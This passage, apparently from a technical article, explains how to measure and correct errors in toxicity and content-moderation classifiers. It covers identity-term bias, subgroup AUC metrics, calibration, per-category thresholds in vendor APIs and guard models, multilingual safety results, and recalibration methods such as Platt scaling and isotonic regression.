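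On HateXplain, Perspective's AUROC was 70.2% and its accuracy 70.6%. That accuracy is higher than the formula allows, because real scores don't follow exact bell curves. Moving the threshold would probably have done little there, because the scores of hateful and harmless posts overlapped too much, so an operator with similar posts would have needed a better classifier. Changing the threshold could have improved Perspective's results on a stream of subtle hate.

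### Changing only the group

Error rates also differed between groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the statements were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of those 200. But error rates are comparable between groups only if the texts about each group are equally difficult, and they may not be.

Hartmann and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they changed only the identity term. They compared sentences such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great", covering 34 terms in about 26,000 pairs of template sentences and 9,000 pairs based on HateXplain. "Gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". An increase of 0.24 would take a harmless sentence from 0.3 to 0.54, over the threshold.

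The effect varied by group and service. Terms for Latino people usually scored lower than "white". Amazon's service had the largest increases, which were for Muslim and Jewish terms in harmless text. OpenAI's service was the least affected overall. Identity terms changed the scores of hateful sentences less because those scores were already near the top of the scale, so the terms mainly cause false positives.

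The template sentences average only five words. The HateXplain sentences are longer, but changing the group named in one can change how hateful it is. One sentence claims that Jews run the government, which is an old conspiracy theory. The same claim about Christians is merely odd, so a classifier that gives the two sentences different scores is not necessarily biased. Also, 85% of the HateXplain sentences that contained the terms were hateful, which leaves few harmless ones to test. A classifier trained on such data could learn to treat the terms themselves as a sign of hate.

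In a third test, the team used SHAP to find which words contributed to the errors. SHAP hides words in various combinations and estimates each word's contribution from the changes in score. "Gay", "muslim" and "jews" were among the words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives, and 26 of the top 50 for Google were identity terms. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped cause the classifiers to miss hateful texts. Because SHAP needs so many queries, the team analyzed only misclassified texts, so the results don't show how often the same words contributed to correct decisions.

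Two of the researchers also read a sample of the errors and sorted them by cause. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 6% of Perspective's false positives and 27% of Microsoft's, with the other services in between. Dialect accounted for 1% to 7%, but that share depends on how many texts in the datasets use a dialect, so it doesn't show that dialect matters less. The two researchers judged that 2% to 13% of the false positives, depending on the service, were actually hateful.

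### What the subgroup AUCs detect

Researchers often report the effect of identity terms with three versions of AUROC from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). For each group, the paper divides the test set into texts that mention the group and all other texts, which it calls the background.

- *Subgroup AUC* is the probability that a harmful text about the group scores above a harmless text about the group.
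- *BPSN AUC* (background positive, subgroup negative) is the probability that a harmful background text scores above a harmless text about the group. A low value points to false positives.
- *BNSP AUC* (background negative, subgroup positive) is the probability that a harmful text about the group scores above a harmless background text. A low value points to missed harm.

They add the *average equality gap*, which detects a shift in the scores even when it causes no errors in ranking. For harmless texts it is

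$$\tfrac12 - P(\text{harmless background text scores above harmless group text})$$

and there is a matching version for harmful texts. Both run from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither side tends to score higher.

In this invented example, the test set contains two harmless and two harmful comments about each of five nationalities, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Comments about | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN | BNSP | Gap (harmless) | False positive rate | Recall |
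|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.90 | – | – | – | – | 0% | 100% |
| Danes | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| Greeks | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.95, 0.98 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| Poles | 0.02, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| Swiss people | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| Irish people | 0.05, 0.60 | 0.68, 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% |

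BPSN is low for Greeks because a harmless comment about them scores 0.80, above a harmful background comment at 0.70. BNSP is low for Poles because a harmful comment about them scores only 0.20. Subgroup AUC is low for Swiss people because the classifier can't rank the comments about them correctly.

For Danes, all three AUCs are perfect, yet the system flags half of the harmless comments. The AUCs are perfect because a threshold of 0.65 would produce no mistakes about Danes or in the background, but the operator is using 0.5. The equality gap detects this problem, which is why Borkan and colleagues include it. None of these metrics detects the problem for Irish people. Their scores are more spread out than the background's but not higher or lower overall, so both equality gaps are zero as well. Borkan and colleagues describe the same blind spot in their own simulations.

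Hartmann and colleagues used an older measure, pinned AUC, which mixes a group's texts with an equal number from the whole dataset. Several of the researchers who introduced pinned AUC later replaced it with the three AUCs, partly because it gives misleading results when some groups have a larger share of toxic texts than others. Hartmann and colleagues limited that problem by balancing toxic and harmless texts within each group.

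### Better ranking with worse errors

Real classifiers can also improve on these measures while performing worse at the threshold. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on Civil Comments in the usual way, then trained it again with more weight on comments about rarely mentioned groups. The figures below are for comments that mention white people.

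| Measure | Ordinary training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 |
| Error rate at 0.5, compared with background | +19.9 points | +21.7 points |
| Expected calibration error, compared with background | +7.7 points | +23.2 points |
| Average score of harmless comments | 0.214 | 0.129 |
| Harmless comments that score above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% |

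Reweighting lowered the average score of these comments because most of the harmless ones moved closer to zero. But a minority moved close to one, and a platform that automatically removes comments above 0.9 would have wrongly removed about 20 times as many as before. Someone who looked only at BPSN would miss this and conclude that reweighting had reduced the bias against these comments.

With ordinary training, the model looked well calibrated overall, with an expected calibration error of 1.3%. Surana found a higher error for every group:

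| Comments that mention | Number | Calibration error | Error rate at 0.5, compared with background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 83 | 14.4% | +11.6 points |
| Gay or lesbian people | 129 | 9.6% | +16.5 |
| Black people | 146 | 9.5% | +16.7 |
| Muslims | 247 | 7.1% | +9.3 |
| White people | 276 | 8.7% | +19.9 |
| Christians | 474 | 4.2% | +3.8 |
| Men | 506 | 4.3% | +5.1 |
| Women | 566 | 3.9% | +3.6 |
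| None of these | 18,217 | 1.0% | – |

Much of the difference in calibration that Surana calls a hidden violation of fairness could be due to sample size. Expected calibration error counts every gap as positive, so chance alone pushes it above zero, especially in small samples. With 83 comments in 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would appear to have a sizable error. The error due to chance is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of texts, and the calibration errors in the table follow that rule quite closely. A fairer comparison would be to repeatedly draw 83 background comments and calculate the calibration error of each sample.

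The increase from reweighting is more reliable because both measurements use the same 276 comments about white people. The error rates are also more reliable, since a small sample makes them less precise but doesn't bias them upward.

A confidence gate helped some groups much more than others. When Surana kept only the 70% of decisions in which the ordinarily trained model was most confident, the overall error rate fell from 5.4% to 0.75%. For comments about women, the difference in error rate from the background almost disappeared. For comments about white people, the error rate was still 11 percentage points higher than the background's, because the model was confident in many of its mistakes. It gave "His skin is white like the Clintons" a toxicity score of 0.91, so the wrong answer would have passed even a gate at 0.9.

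## Measuring one threshold across harm categories

A platform that sets its threshold at 0.7 for both threats and insults applies the same number to two separate scores, so the two settings aren't equivalent. The harms differ in how common they are, how many examples the classifier learned from, and how clearly the policy defines them. Some vendors' scores also measure how severe a harm is instead of how likely it is.

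Suppose that 5% of comments are insults and 0.1% are threats, and that at a threshold of 0.7 the classifier catches 80% of each and wrongly flags 1% of the comments outside each category. About 81% of the insult flags would be right, but only 7% of the threat flags. Now suppose that a vendor calibrated both scores on data in which 10% of texts were insults and 10% were threats, and that only the prevalence has changed since. A comment with an insult score of 0.7 would have a 52.5% chance of being an insult, while one with a threat score of 0.7 would have a 2% chance of being a threat.

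Labels on Bluesky, which publishes its moderation decisions, are at least as uneven. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected 10.7 million labels that Bluesky put on posts in 2025 for *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*. About 7.4 million were for pornography and only 10,000 for self-harm. These counts don't measure true prevalence because they leave out posts Bluesky missed, but missed posts are unlikely to explain a 700-fold difference.

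The same audit suggests how much the definition of a category matters. The researchers judged samples of about 111 posts per label and counted a label as correct if the post was unsafe in any way. Precision was 100% for pornography and 80% for graphic media, which software labels within seconds, mostly from images. It was 67% for "intolerant" posts and 51% for "rude" ones, although human moderators apply those labels. If two groups of people disagree about half of the rude posts, no threshold on a rudeness score can satisfy both. (Some of the disagreement has another cause, since 97% of the rude posts were replies and the researchers saw them without the rest of the conversation.)

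Uneven training data can also shift the scores. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe a guard model from the company Reflection that gives each text 14 scores, one per harm category. A training example labeled as fraud may also belong in the illegal activity category without having that label. Treating every missing label as a "no" would have given rare categories far more negative examples than positive ones and pushed their scores down. The team therefore gave each harmful example at most one explicit "no", in an unrelated category, and never gave a category more of these than it had positive examples. A classifier trained without such precautions could need a much lower threshold for its rare categories.

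Sometimes the policy behind the scores doesn't cover the harm. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on rules from national AI regulations, OpenAI's moderation endpoint caught at most 1% of violations. Many of those rules have no counterpart among OpenAI's 13 categories, so lowering a threshold would be the wrong fix. gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that received the relevant rule with each text, caught 94% of the plainly worded violations. OpenAI's endpoint also blocked only 46% of harmful medical queries in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026). The paper suggests gaps in the training data as a likely cause, but OpenAI also has no category for dangerous medical advice.

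### What vendors' scores stand for

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) calls the current moderation model's scores "calibrated", meaning that they represent the probability of a policy violation more accurately than the previous model's scores did. This doesn't guarantee that 70% of texts scored 0.7 are violations. The announcement includes no calibration results for any category and doesn't describe the mix of texts on which OpenAI calibrated the scores. The probability also refers to violations of OpenAI's own policies, which classify abuse aimed at chess players as harassment and abuse aimed at a religion as hate. An operator who counts both as hate therefore can't treat the hate score as the probability of a violation of its own policy.

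OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds behind the endpoint's yes/no flags. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that the endpoint flagged an image for violence with a score of 0.35. Another user replies that the thresholds are unpublished, are not 0.5 and probably vary by category. The thread is not an official account, but if the developer copied the output correctly, the example rules out a universal threshold of 0.5. Under the cost rule, flagging at 0.35 would be right if the score were calibrated and missing violence were about twice as bad as a wrongful flag.

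A developer who ignores the flags and applies 0.5 to every score would let that image through. A low score can also mean that the endpoint did not evaluate the category. It supports only text for some categories, including harassment and sexual content about minors, and returns a score of exactly zero for them when an image is sent without text.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports results for each category as AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Like average precision, AUPRC summarizes precision across all levels of recall.

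| Broad category | AUPRC | Narrower category | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Sexual content about minors | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic violence | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent to self-harm | 0.826 |
| | | Instructions for self-harm | 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening harassment | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening hate | 0.711 |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 | Violent illicit advice | 0.725 |

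Every narrower category has a lower AUPRC than the broad one it belongs to, and threatening harassment has the lowest of all. An operator who uses one threshold for harassment and threats should therefore expect different errors in each. But the table probably exaggerates how much worse the model is at threats, because narrower categories are usually rarer and AUPRC tends to fall as prevalence falls, even if the model separates harmful from harmless texts equally well. The document omits the share of harmful texts in each category, so readers can't correct for this. It also doesn't report precision or recall for OpenAI's own flags. The document is dated June 2026, but the tests are from September 2024.

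Microsoft's filter uses severity levels instead. Microsoft defines low, medium and high separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and by default the filter blocks text rated medium or above in any of the four categories. In Microsoft's examples, "I hate you! You are so stupid" is low-severity hate and gets through, while telling someone to kill themselves is medium-severity self-harm and is blocked. A message from someone asking for help with thoughts of self-harm is low severity, so it also gets through. That suits a filter that blocks text, but a service looking for people at risk would miss the message at the same threshold.

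With written definitions, an operator knows what "medium" is supposed to mean in each category. But Microsoft's page gives no precision or recall for any category, so the operator can't tell from it how often the classifier assigns a severity level correctly. The page also describes the "low" setting as the least restrictive, although that setting flags the most content, so an operator who follows the description could choose the opposite of what they want.

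Google calculates both a probability score and a severity score. In a sample response in Google's *Safety and content filters*, dangerous content has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43. Operators on Google's cloud platform can block on probability alone or on either score, but the separate Gemini API uses only probability, according to Google's *Safety settings*.

A text with a low probability and a high severity could therefore pass one Google service and fail another, even if an operator chose "block only high" on both. The default method is hard to check because Google's documentation is inconsistent. The cloud guide says that the default uses both scores, but *SafetySetting*, an older reference page that Google no longer updates, says that it uses probability alone.

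### Six harms in the SITO study

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, measured errors by category in Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for platforms with young users. Tuteliq, the vendor, engaged ImproveIT Solutions to arrange the study and gave free access to the service. ImproveIT Solutions commissioned and paid for the study. Tuzhykov designed it and drew the conclusions independently, and Tuteliq saw the manuscript only to correct factual errors.

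The test has 2,332 cases in English, Ukrainian and mixed speech, all written by language models. Of these, 1,179 are harmful. A case counts as harmful if it is a perpetrator's message, a victim's account of harm that is still happening, or someone else's report of an ongoing incident. Most of the harmless cases are hard negatives, such as genuine bank warnings, friendly bets, victims' accounts of scams that are over, and edited versions of harmful messages. Another language model checked every label, and Tuzhykov reviewed the disagreements and a sample of the rest.

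Tuzhykov counted a case as flagged if the service recommended an action such as human review or blocking. The English results were:

| Harm | Recall | False positive rate | AUROC | Conservative precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud (tricking people into sending money) | 84.9% | 0.0% | 0.959 | 19.5% |
| Recruiting people to launder money | 94.1% | 1.7% | 0.997 | 12.8% |
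| Social engineering | 92.5% | 4.3% | 0.952 | 8.3% |
| Romance scams | 85.5% | 0.0% | 0.985 | 20.0% |
| Gambling harm | 85.6% | 0.0% | 1.000 | 20.0% |
| Bullying | 89.1% | 1.7% | 0.960 | 11.9% |

The precision figures are conservative because they combine the lower end of the confidence interval for recall with the upper end for the false positive rate. For payment fraud, the classifier flagged no harmless cases, but with fewer than 120 of them in the test, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, four out of five flags would be wrong if 1% of messages were harmful. With the observed rates, precision would be 18% to 36% in the three categories that had false positives and 100% in the others, so the test leaves precision very uncertain. Ordinary traffic contains fewer messages that resemble scams than the test does, so precision on a platform might be higher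 than the conservative figures.

The differences in recall are also less certain than they look in the table. With 117 to 120 harmful English cases per category, a standard test of whether all six recall rates are equal gives p = 0.10, so chance could explain the spread. When Tuzhykov repeated the whole test twice on the same release, recall in a category moved by up to 3.4 points, and 3.2% of all cases got a different decision in at least one run. The false positives were more concentrated, with five of the nine in social engineering.

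For gambling harm, the service's risk score had an AUROC of 1.000, which means some threshold would have made no mistakes. Yet the service recommended no action on 17 of the 118 harmful cases (14.4%) because of how it turned scores into actions.

Payment fraud had almost the same recall and also no false positives, but its AUROC was 0.959, so some fraudulent messages scored below harmless ones, and no threshold could have caught all the fraud without flagging harmless messages. Gambling needs a different threshold, while payment fraud needs better scores, but an operator who looked only at recall and false positives would think they had the same problem. Even for gambling, a perfect ranking of 236 synthetic cases doesn't guarantee a perfect ranking of real messages.

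Recall also depended on who was speaking. Across all languages, the service flagged 95.1% of perpetrators' messages, 89.9% of victims' accounts and only 63.6% of reports by third parties. At the same threshold, a platform that relies on bystanders would miss a much larger share of harm than one that mostly sees perpetrators' own messages. Tuteliq offers special settings for reports of harm, which the main test didn't use. In a later run, Tuzhykov told the service which conversations came from a helpline, and recall on those fell from 92.9% to 87.6%. But the vendor had released a new version between the two runs, so the setting may not be the only cause.

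Some kinds of harm within a category were much harder to detect than others. Recall was 58.8% for love bombing (overwhelming someone with affection to gain their trust), compared with 85.5% for all English romance scams, and 66.7% for rumors and social exclusion, compared with 89.1% for all English bullying. These subtypes had only 21 to 37 cases each, but they are alike in that nobody has yet asked for money or made an open threat.

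Real recall could be considerably lower because the texts are synthetic. Claude and Gemini models wrote most of the messages, and the service caught 93.6% of the harmful ones from Claude and 89.5% of those from Gemini. It caught only 19 of the 28 harmful messages (67.9%) from a third model, Qwen 3.6 Plus. That sample is small, but the size of the drop is a reason not to assume that recall would be 85% or 94% on messages written by people.

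### Ukrainian and mixed speech

Tuteliq lists Ukrainian as a beta language, yet the service caught at least as much harm in Ukrainian as in English. It also did well on Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian that many people speak in Ukraine.

| Language | Cases | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,410 | 88.6% | 1.3% |
| Ukrainian, original | 337 | 92.6% | 4.3% |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 238 | 94.1% | 0.8% |
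| Surzhyk | 95 | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Switching between Ukrainian and Russian | 84 | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Switching between Ukrainian and English | 85 | 100.0% | 2.3% |
| Ukrainian in Latin script | 83 | 97.6% | 0.0% |

These results are evidence against a universal English advantage. Yao and colleagues did find an advantage for English, but they tested intent recognition, not harm detection.

Most of the texts differ between the English and Ukrainian sets, so the recall rates are not directly comparable. The English set also includes all of the difficult Qwen messages, and without them its recall would have been about 89.5%. The fairest comparison uses the 238 translated cases and their English originals. The service classified four pairs correctly only in English and seven only in Ukrainian, a difference well within chance (p = 0.55). This supports the conclusion that the service did about equally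 well in both languages, but not that it did better in Ukrainian.

Harmless texts originally written in Ukrainian had a false positive rate of 4.3%, compared with 1.3% in English. All seven false positives in original Ukrainian were harmful messages that a language model had edited to make them harmless. The service flagged seven of 36 such edited texts in original Ukrainian, three of 111 in English and none of the 12 translated into Ukrainian. The edits in Ukrainian may have left some of the harm in place, or the service may detect small changes less well in Ukrainian, but the test is too small to tell. The test also doesn't show how the service handles the spelling and slang of real Surzhyk speakers, because language models wrote the Surzhyk messages too.

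### Fourteen categories in a guard model

Ovalle and colleagues report Iris Content Guard's recall by category on Reflection's own English benchmark, which includes many borderline cases. They used the highest of each text's 14 scores and chose a threshold that flagged at most 5% of safe requests. They chose a separate threshold for chatbots' answers, and did the same for seven other models. The table shows eight of the 14 categories.

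| Category | Requests caught by Iris | Requests caught by the best other model | Answers caught by Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 61.1% | 65.6% | 91.7% |
| Sex crimes | 73.6% | 56.3% | 95.2% |
| Self-harm | 75.3% | 68.8% | 93.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 76.3% | 80.6% | 97.3% |
| Violence | 77.1% | 58.3% | 86.2% |
| Hate and harassment | 85.0% | 78.8% | 94.9% |
| Fraud | 87.5% | 79.5% | 100.0% |
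| Coercive control and grooming | 88.3% | 70.8% | 89.5% |

At the same threshold, Iris caught 88% of harmful requests about coercive control but only 61% of those about chemical weapons. The 95% confidence intervals (roughly 81% to 93% and 53% to 68%) are far apart, so the difference on the benchmark is real. Most operators would presumably prefer the opposite, because they would rather miss a manipulative message than a request for help with a chemical weapon.

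Iris caught 92% of harmful answers about chemical weapons, so the subject alone doesn't make harm hard to detect. Answers may be easier to classify than requests because they contain the dangerous details that a vague request leaves out. The models also had different weak points. Iris caught about 77% in both violence and cyberattacks, whereas the best results among the other models were 58% for violence and 81% for cyberattacks. An operator who changes models therefore can't reuse the old adjustments for each category.

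Ovalle and colleagues give no false positive rates by category, which makes it hard to choose a remedy. If harmful requests about chemical weapons consistently score too low, a lower threshold for that category would help. But if their scores overlap with those of harmless chemistry questions, a lower threshold would flag questions from many students.

### Many categories at once

A system with many categories usually flags a text when any one score reaches its threshold, so the false positives add up. If category $i$ wrongly flags a share $f_i$ of harmless texts and the errors are independent, the share that draws at least one wrong flag is

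$$1 - \prod_i (1 - f_i).$$

If ten categories each flag 1% of harmless texts and their errors are independent, the whole system flags $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, of harmless texts. At 1% prevalence and 80% recall, that increase would lower precision from 45% to 8%. To keep the whole system at 1%, an operator has to hold each category to about 0.1%.

Errors in different categories are rarely independent. A joke about robbing a bank might set off both the violence score and the crime score, and two wrong flags on one text count only once in the total. The total would be 1% if the errors in all ten categories fell on the same texts, and 10% if they never overlapped. Independence is close to the worst case. An operator can measure the true total by running every category on the same harmless texts.

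At its default threshold of 0.5 for each category, Iris Content Guard flagged 11.6% of safe requests and 5.8% of safe answers. If its 14 categories had equal and independent errors, each would have flagged about 0.9% of safe requests. A vendor could therefore truthfully report a false positive rate below 1% for every category, even though the system as a whole flags more than one in nine safe requests.

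SITO doesn't measure this effect, because Tuzhykov sent each message only to the detector for its own harm. If a platform ran all six detectors on every English message and their errors were independent, the false positive rates in the table would add up to between 7% and 8%. The real total would probably be lower, since a genuine bank warning may look like fraud but rarely looks like bullying. But Tuteliq supports 15 harms, and the total could be higher if a platform switched on all of them.

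Combining categories also raises recall, because a harmful text counts as caught even if the wrong category flags it. Iris caught 86.5% of harmful sexual requests when any of the 14 scores could trigger a flag, but 74.0% when only the score for sexual content counted. For illegal activities, recall fell from 76.4% to 66.4%. A flag in the wrong category does little damage if the platform only needs to send the text to a reviewer. But a platform that blocks some categories and only logs others should use the lower figures, since the wrong category may lead to the wrong action.

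## Finding the cause of a difference and recalibrating

When one threshold gives different error rates in two languages or harm categories, the right fix depends on the cause. Harm may be more common in one of them. The classifier may give every text in one of them a higher or lower score, or it may be worse there at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. Annotators may also have used a different standard for what counts as harmful. Recalibration, which converts a classifier's scores into better estimates of the probability of harm, fixes only some of these problems.

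### Four causes in one model

Suppose a classifier's raw scores can take any value. In English, the scores of harmless texts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful texts follow a curve of the same width with a mean of 2. At a threshold of 1.645, the false positive rate is 5% and recall is 64%. If 10% of texts are harmful, precision is 59%.

Each row below the first changes one thing in a second language and keeps the threshold.

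| | Flag rate | False positive rate | Recall | Precision | AUROC | Harmful share at a score of 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.9% | 5% | 64% | 59% | 0.92 | 29% |
| Only 1% of texts are harmful | 5.6% | 5% | 64% | 11% | 0.92 | 4% |
| All scores are 0.5 higher | 19.4% | 12.6% | 80% | 41% | 0.92 | 13% |
| Harmful texts have a mean of 1 | 7.1% | 5% | 26% | 37% | 0.76 | 26% |
| Annotators also call 5% of the harmless texts harmful | 10.9% | 5% | 46% | 61% | 0.79 | 32% |

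Rarer harm lowers precision and the flag rate (the share of all texts that the system flags), but it doesn't change recall or the false positive rate. Higher scores raise recall and the false positive rate but don't change AUROC, because the texts stay in the same order. When harmful texts score closer to harmless ones, AUROC falls, and recall falls with no reduction in false positives.

In the last row, the classifier flags exactly the same texts as in English, but recall appears to fall by 18 points because these annotators call more texts harmful and most of the extra texts have low scores. AUROC falls too, which makes the classifier look misleadingly bad at the language.

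An operator can look for the cause in this order:

1. Have one team label a sample of texts in both languages, to rule out a difference between annotators.
2. Compare AUROC under those labels, on parallel items if possible. A lower AUROC means that the classifier separates harmful from harmless texts less well in that language.
3. If AUROC is about the same, compare recall and the false positive rate. If both are higher or both are lower, the scores have shifted.
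4. If both rates match and only precision differs, the cause is prevalence.

The flag rate can be measured without labels, but it is easy to misread. If recall $r$ and the false positive rate $f$ have not changed, a flag rate of $F$ implies a prevalence of $(F-f)/(r-f)$. In the row where all scores are 0.5 higher, this formula gives 24%, although only 10% of texts are harmful. Labeling some of the flagged texts would reveal the mistake. If prevalence had risen to 24%, about 80% of the flags would be correct, but with the shifted scores only 41% are.

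A *reliability diagram*, which plots the share of harmful texts at each score, gives more detail. In this model, the log-odds of harm rise in a straight line with the score $s$:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid s)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid s)} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + d\,s - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

where $\pi$ is prevalence, $d$ is the distance between the two means, and harmless texts have a mean of 0. For English, the line is $2s - 4.2$. Raising every score by 0.5 makes it $2s - 5.2$, and lowering prevalence to 1% makes it $2s - 6.6$. Both changes slide the curve sideways without changing its shape, so the diagram can't distinguish shifted scores from rarer harm. Weaker separation does change the shape, because the line becomes $s - 2.7$, with half the slope. With the stricter annotators, the harmful share never drops below 5%, however low the score. A floor like that is a reason to relabel some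 low-scoring texts, although a classifier that is blind to one type of harm would produce one too.

Real differences usually have several causes at once. If the bell curves are roughly right, an operator can take a shift and a loss of separation apart with two error rates, because

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(\text{recall}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false positive rate})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For HaloGuard 2.0, the guard model that made far more errors in Hindi than in English, the published error rates imply a distance of 3.4 in English and 1.9 in Hindi. Harmless Hindi answers score about half a standard deviation higher than harmless English ones, and harmful Hindi answers score about 0.9 lower than harmful English ones. At a distance of 1.9, no threshold could bring both error rates below 17%, so Hindi needs a better model more than it needs a new threshold.

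In Mazzoni and Failla's tests, giving Laya similar past decisions often shifted how many posts it judged to be violations without improving how well it separated violations from harmless posts. Jev's separation generally did improve. Someone who looked only at recall could mistake a higher flag rate for better separation.

### Hard texts and hard languages

A lower AUROC in one language doesn't show whether the classifier handles the whole language badly or fails on particular texts, perhaps because of poor translations. Psychologists use *item response theory* for a similar problem in exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from a table of who answered which questions correctly.

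Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied it to chatbots. They sent 315 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, each in ten languages, to 61 model configurations (a model with particular sampling settings) and collected ten replies to each version. A language model judged whether each of the 1.9 million replies was safe. The study therefore measures refusals by chatbots, not harm scores from a classifier. Its model of a safe reply is

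$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The term $\theta_j$ is the chatbot's general safety, and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much safer or less safe it is in language $L$. The prompt's difficulty has three parts: $\beta_i$ is its difficulty in English, $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty that language $L$ adds to every prompt, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the further difficulty it adds to this particular prompt. The factor $\alpha_i$ is larger for prompts that distinguish safe chatbots from unsafe ones more sharply.

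A chatbot with a safety of 2, given a prompt with a difficulty of 0, replies safely 88% of the time in English when $\alpha_i$ is 1 and $\delta_{jL}$ is 0. If Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt, the rate falls to 82% in Swahili. If this particular prompt is also 1.5 harder in Swahili, the rate falls to 50%. Most of the drop then comes from the prompt, so someone should read the translation before attributing the drop to the chatbot's general performance in Swahili.

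The data alone cannot separate $\gamma_L$ from $\tau_{iL}$, because adding 0.3 to the difficulty of Swahili and subtracting 0.3 from the extra difficulty of every Swahili prompt would give the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their extra difficulty close to zero. The accuracy of the estimates depends on this choice and on their further assumption that most other prompts have little extra difficulty.

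Of the 275 other prompts, 44% were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Prompts about theft and weapons were common among those whose difficulty increased most. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation, but it mattered in extreme cases. Six of the most extreme prompts were badly mistranslated, including one in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers also examined 30 extreme prompts with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution.

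In 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 that used xAI's Grok, the chatbot gave unsafe replies most often in English. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22% of English prompts and 12% of Bengali ones. The researchers found that the Bengali rate was rarely lower because Grok had failed to understand the prompts.

A platform could fit the same model to classifiers by replacing "replied safely" with "flagged the text". It would need results from many classifiers, because one classifier's misses could mean either that a text is hard or that the classifier is weak. A platform with only one classifier can make a rougher comparison on parallel items by subtracting each text's English log-odds from its Javanese log-odds. If the average difference is about the same for harmful and harmless texts, the scores have shifted. If only the harmful texts score lower in Javanese, the classifier separates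 the two groups less well in that language. Texts whose difference is far from their group's average are worth checking for translation errors.

### Three ways to recalibrate

The three standard methods learn a correction from labeled texts outside the classifier's training data. They start from the log-odds of the score, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or from another raw score. For a guard model, $z$ is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe".

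*Temperature scaling* divides $z$ by one number, the temperature $T$, and converts the result back to a probability. The operator chooses the temperature that makes the observed labels most likely. A temperature above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5. For example, a score of 0.99 (log-odds of 4.6) becomes 0.85 at a temperature of 2.7 and 0.62 at a temperature of 9. Those are the lowest and highest temperatures that Hu fitted to six general-purpose language models, all of which were overconfident.

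*Platt scaling* also allows a shift. It replaces $z$ with $az + b$ and chooses $a$ and $b$ in the same way. This is a logistic regression with the score as its only input. In the bell-curve model, Platt scaling with enough data would recover the straight lines above, such as $a = 2$ and $b = -4.2$ for English. If all scores are 0.5 higher in the second language, its $b$ becomes $-5.2$. A threshold of 29% on the recalibrated scores then corresponds to a raw score of 1.645 in English and 2.145 in the second language, so both languages again have a 5% false positive rate and 64% recall.

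Temperature scaling could not make that repair, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature. In Hu's results, Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of harmless items after temperature scaling, though with less confidence. Its confidence was off by 73 points on harmless items but only 3 points on harmful ones. This gap suggests that the model's scores need to be shifted as well as temperature-scaled.

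Hu's finding that temperature scaling leaves all decisions unchanged is true at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. With a temperature of 9, a score needs log-odds of about 20 before scaling to reach 0.9 afterwards, so a gate at 0.9 might send nearly everything to reviewers. An operator who recalibrates has to set the threshold again.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of harm. It sorts the labeled texts by score and merges neighbors wherever the harmful share would fall as the score rises. Suppose six texts, from the lowest score to the highest, are harmless, harmful, harmless, harmless, harmful and harmful. The method merges the second, third and fourth texts because the harmful one scores lower than the two harmless ones. The resulting probabilities are 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1 and 1.

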